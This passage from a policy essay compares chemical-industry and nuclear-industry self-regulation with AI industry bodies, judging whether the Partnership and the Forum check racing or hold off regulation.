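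Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, but so were companies whose factories polluted more than similar factories. When King and Lenox compared yearly improvement, allowing for differences such as size and past emissions, they found no evidence that membership had made companies improve faster.

The comparison with non-members matters because members could truthfully say they were getting cleaner even if the programme had no effect. If both groups cut their emissions by 5 percent a year, a member could report its cut in a brochure and credit the programme, although non-members had achieved the same without it. King and Lenox call this kind of cover a "smoke screen", because membership makes good and bad companies look alike. But if the programme had also taught non-members to pollute less, their method would miss that effect.

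The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that a modern management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a new, mandatory security programme had outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that effective programmes tend to have clear, impartial checks, often by third parties, and to face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise, which would mean that critics who called the programme weak helped improve it.

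### Why nuclear inspection worked better

US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls its success surprising. The title comes from a utility chief executive's remark that every licensed operator was "a hostage of every other", since one more accident could close the whole industry.

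*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) draws on Rees to explain how the institute works. By 2010 its teams had reviewed plants more than 1,200 times, an average of over 16 reviews per plant. The teams report their findings to the company's chief executive in person. Once a year the institute gathers the chief executives and shows them every company's grade, from one (best) to five (worst), a practice one chief executive called "management by embarrassment".

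Embarrassment was not always enough. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, inspectors found that managers would not enforce proper standards, and a review a year later found serious problems again. The institute's president wrote to the owner's chief executive and met him privately, with little effect. An industry panel then criticised the company's leaders so harshly that the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes, and safety improved.

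The institute cannot close a plant itself, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can, and King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed the commission its own assessment. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown. Insurance also puts pressure on plants. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* described plans to connect insurance with the institute when the institute was new, and Ellis, a former head of the institute, lists insurance rates among the things that hold plants accountable. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, claims that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points out that US law makes plants share the cost of a large accident, which gives each a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

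US nuclear plants produced less than 50 percent of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010, and unplanned shutdowns fell faster after Three Mile Island. The institute cannot take all the credit for these improvements, because regulation also changed after the accident, a few experienced companies took over many plants, and new pricing rules rewarded reliable operation. Unlike the chemical industry, the nuclear industry also had no large group of non-members to compare with members.

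Two features of the institute complicate common criticisms of the Forum. Its board consists of industry executives because its founders feared that companies would not accept an outside board as legitimate. It also keeps its reports confidential. Its inspectors softened their language to protect companies when reports went to the whole industry, and they became more candid after the institute limited each report to the plant's owner. An industry board and confidential reports therefore do not prove that a body is weak, if someone else can act when a company refuses to.

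### What the AI bodies lack

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | The Partnership | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Each company checks itself | Teams of expert inspectors | Nobody, though some companies publish case studies | Each company, with any assessors it chooses |
| Who takes part at the top | Chief executives sign the reports | Chief executives sit on the board | Directors from companies and non-profits | Mostly policy executives |
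| What members learn about a poor performer | Whatever comes up in meetings | Its grade | Whatever it publishes | Whatever it chooses to share |
| What happens if it refuses to improve | Gentle pressure, with expulsion possible | Pressure from peers, insurers and a regulator | No published penalty | No published penalty |

The AI bodies have much more in common with early Responsible Care than with the nuclear institute. But the Forum avoids one of the chemical programme's faults, adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide among better ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem. The Forum requires companies to have a safety record before they can join, and its members have scored better than outsiders on published measures of safety.

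Lenox also discusses moral hazard, in which a company makes less effort once membership protects its reputation. The Forum has little protection against this. It publishes no procedure for removing a company whose practices get worse, and several members have weakened their promises to pause and remained in good standing.

The nuclear industry also had less to gain from taking risks. Regulators set the price of most nuclear power in the institute's early years, so a utility could not profit greatly by cutting corners. In the two-lab example, its payoff for going fast alone would be well below 8. An AI lab that gets ahead can win customers, investment and chips. The labs may also doubt that one company's accident would close them all. Taylor and Wolak note that an industry-wide nuclear shutdown is believable because electricity has other sources, whereas people regard finance as too essential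 to close. If governments come to see AI as too essential to close, labs will have less reason to police one another.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, officials considered a version of the nuclear institute for oil drilling. They proposed it as an addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The AI companies, by contrast, built their joint bodies before there was much regulation of AI.

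### Did the bodies hold off regulation?

Members of the Forum have taken very different positions on regulation. Two months before its launch, Altman invited "regulatory interventions" in testimony to Congress, as Confino noted. OpenAI and Anthropic have since lobbied for licensing, and Amodei has called for an agency that could block unsafe models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly opposed new rules in 2026. Membership evidently doesn't commit a company to any particular view, so it is hard to describe the Forum as a joint campaign against regulation. But this also means a company can benefit from a safety body's reputation while lobbying against safety laws on its own.

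*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI companies' influence over regulation threatens the rule of law. Regulatory capture means that regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. The paper is about the industry as a whole, and blaming the Forum would require a more direct link, such as a legislator who voted against a bill because the Forum was already handling the issue.

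The nearest known case came in 2026, when the White House put off creating a federal regulator until Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed on standards. Self-regulation did take the place of a law, at least for a time, but the three labs responded by planning the Standards Authority rather than turning to the Forum.

In other cases, law has followed voluntary practice. The disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU resemble the company frameworks that the Forum had described and compared, and US agencies and the EU have drawn on the Partnership's work. If either body had existed only to prevent regulation, it would have failed.

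These laws are still consistent with Ochigame's argument. They mostly require companies to disclose and follow their own plans, so they are a good example of moderate rules that do not interfere much with profits. By helping to define what counts as a sensible rule, the industry may have made disclosure laws more likely and strict limits less likely. The passage of a disclosure law does not show which effect was larger.

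### Judging the Partnership and the Forum

The Partnership is a weak check on frontier labs, for the reason Access Now gave. But calling it weak is too harsh for its work on synthetic media and the treatment of data workers, where some companies made specific commitments or had to account for what they did. The evidence of ethics washing is strongest for its early years, when it softened its members' objections to risk-assessment software and said nothing against facial recognition. The evidence is weaker today. In July 2026 the Partnership announced that its field has enough principles and too little proof that companies act on them, which an organisation trying to take undeserved credit would be unlikely to say.

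The Forum is also a weak check on racing, since a member can follow all its guidance and still release a model as fast as it likes. It may be quite useful as a channel for warnings, but it has published too little for outsiders to tell. On safety-washing, its technical papers are fairly candid, and in the one on biological thresholds the Forum acknowledges that members have not agreed on what counts as significant help. The Forum is less careful in its publicity, where it has claimed "concrete" improvements from its information exchange that outsiders cannot check, and a key role in pioneering safety frameworks that others had started. It has taken more credit than the public evidence supports, but that is a milder fault than setting up a body to keep regulation away.
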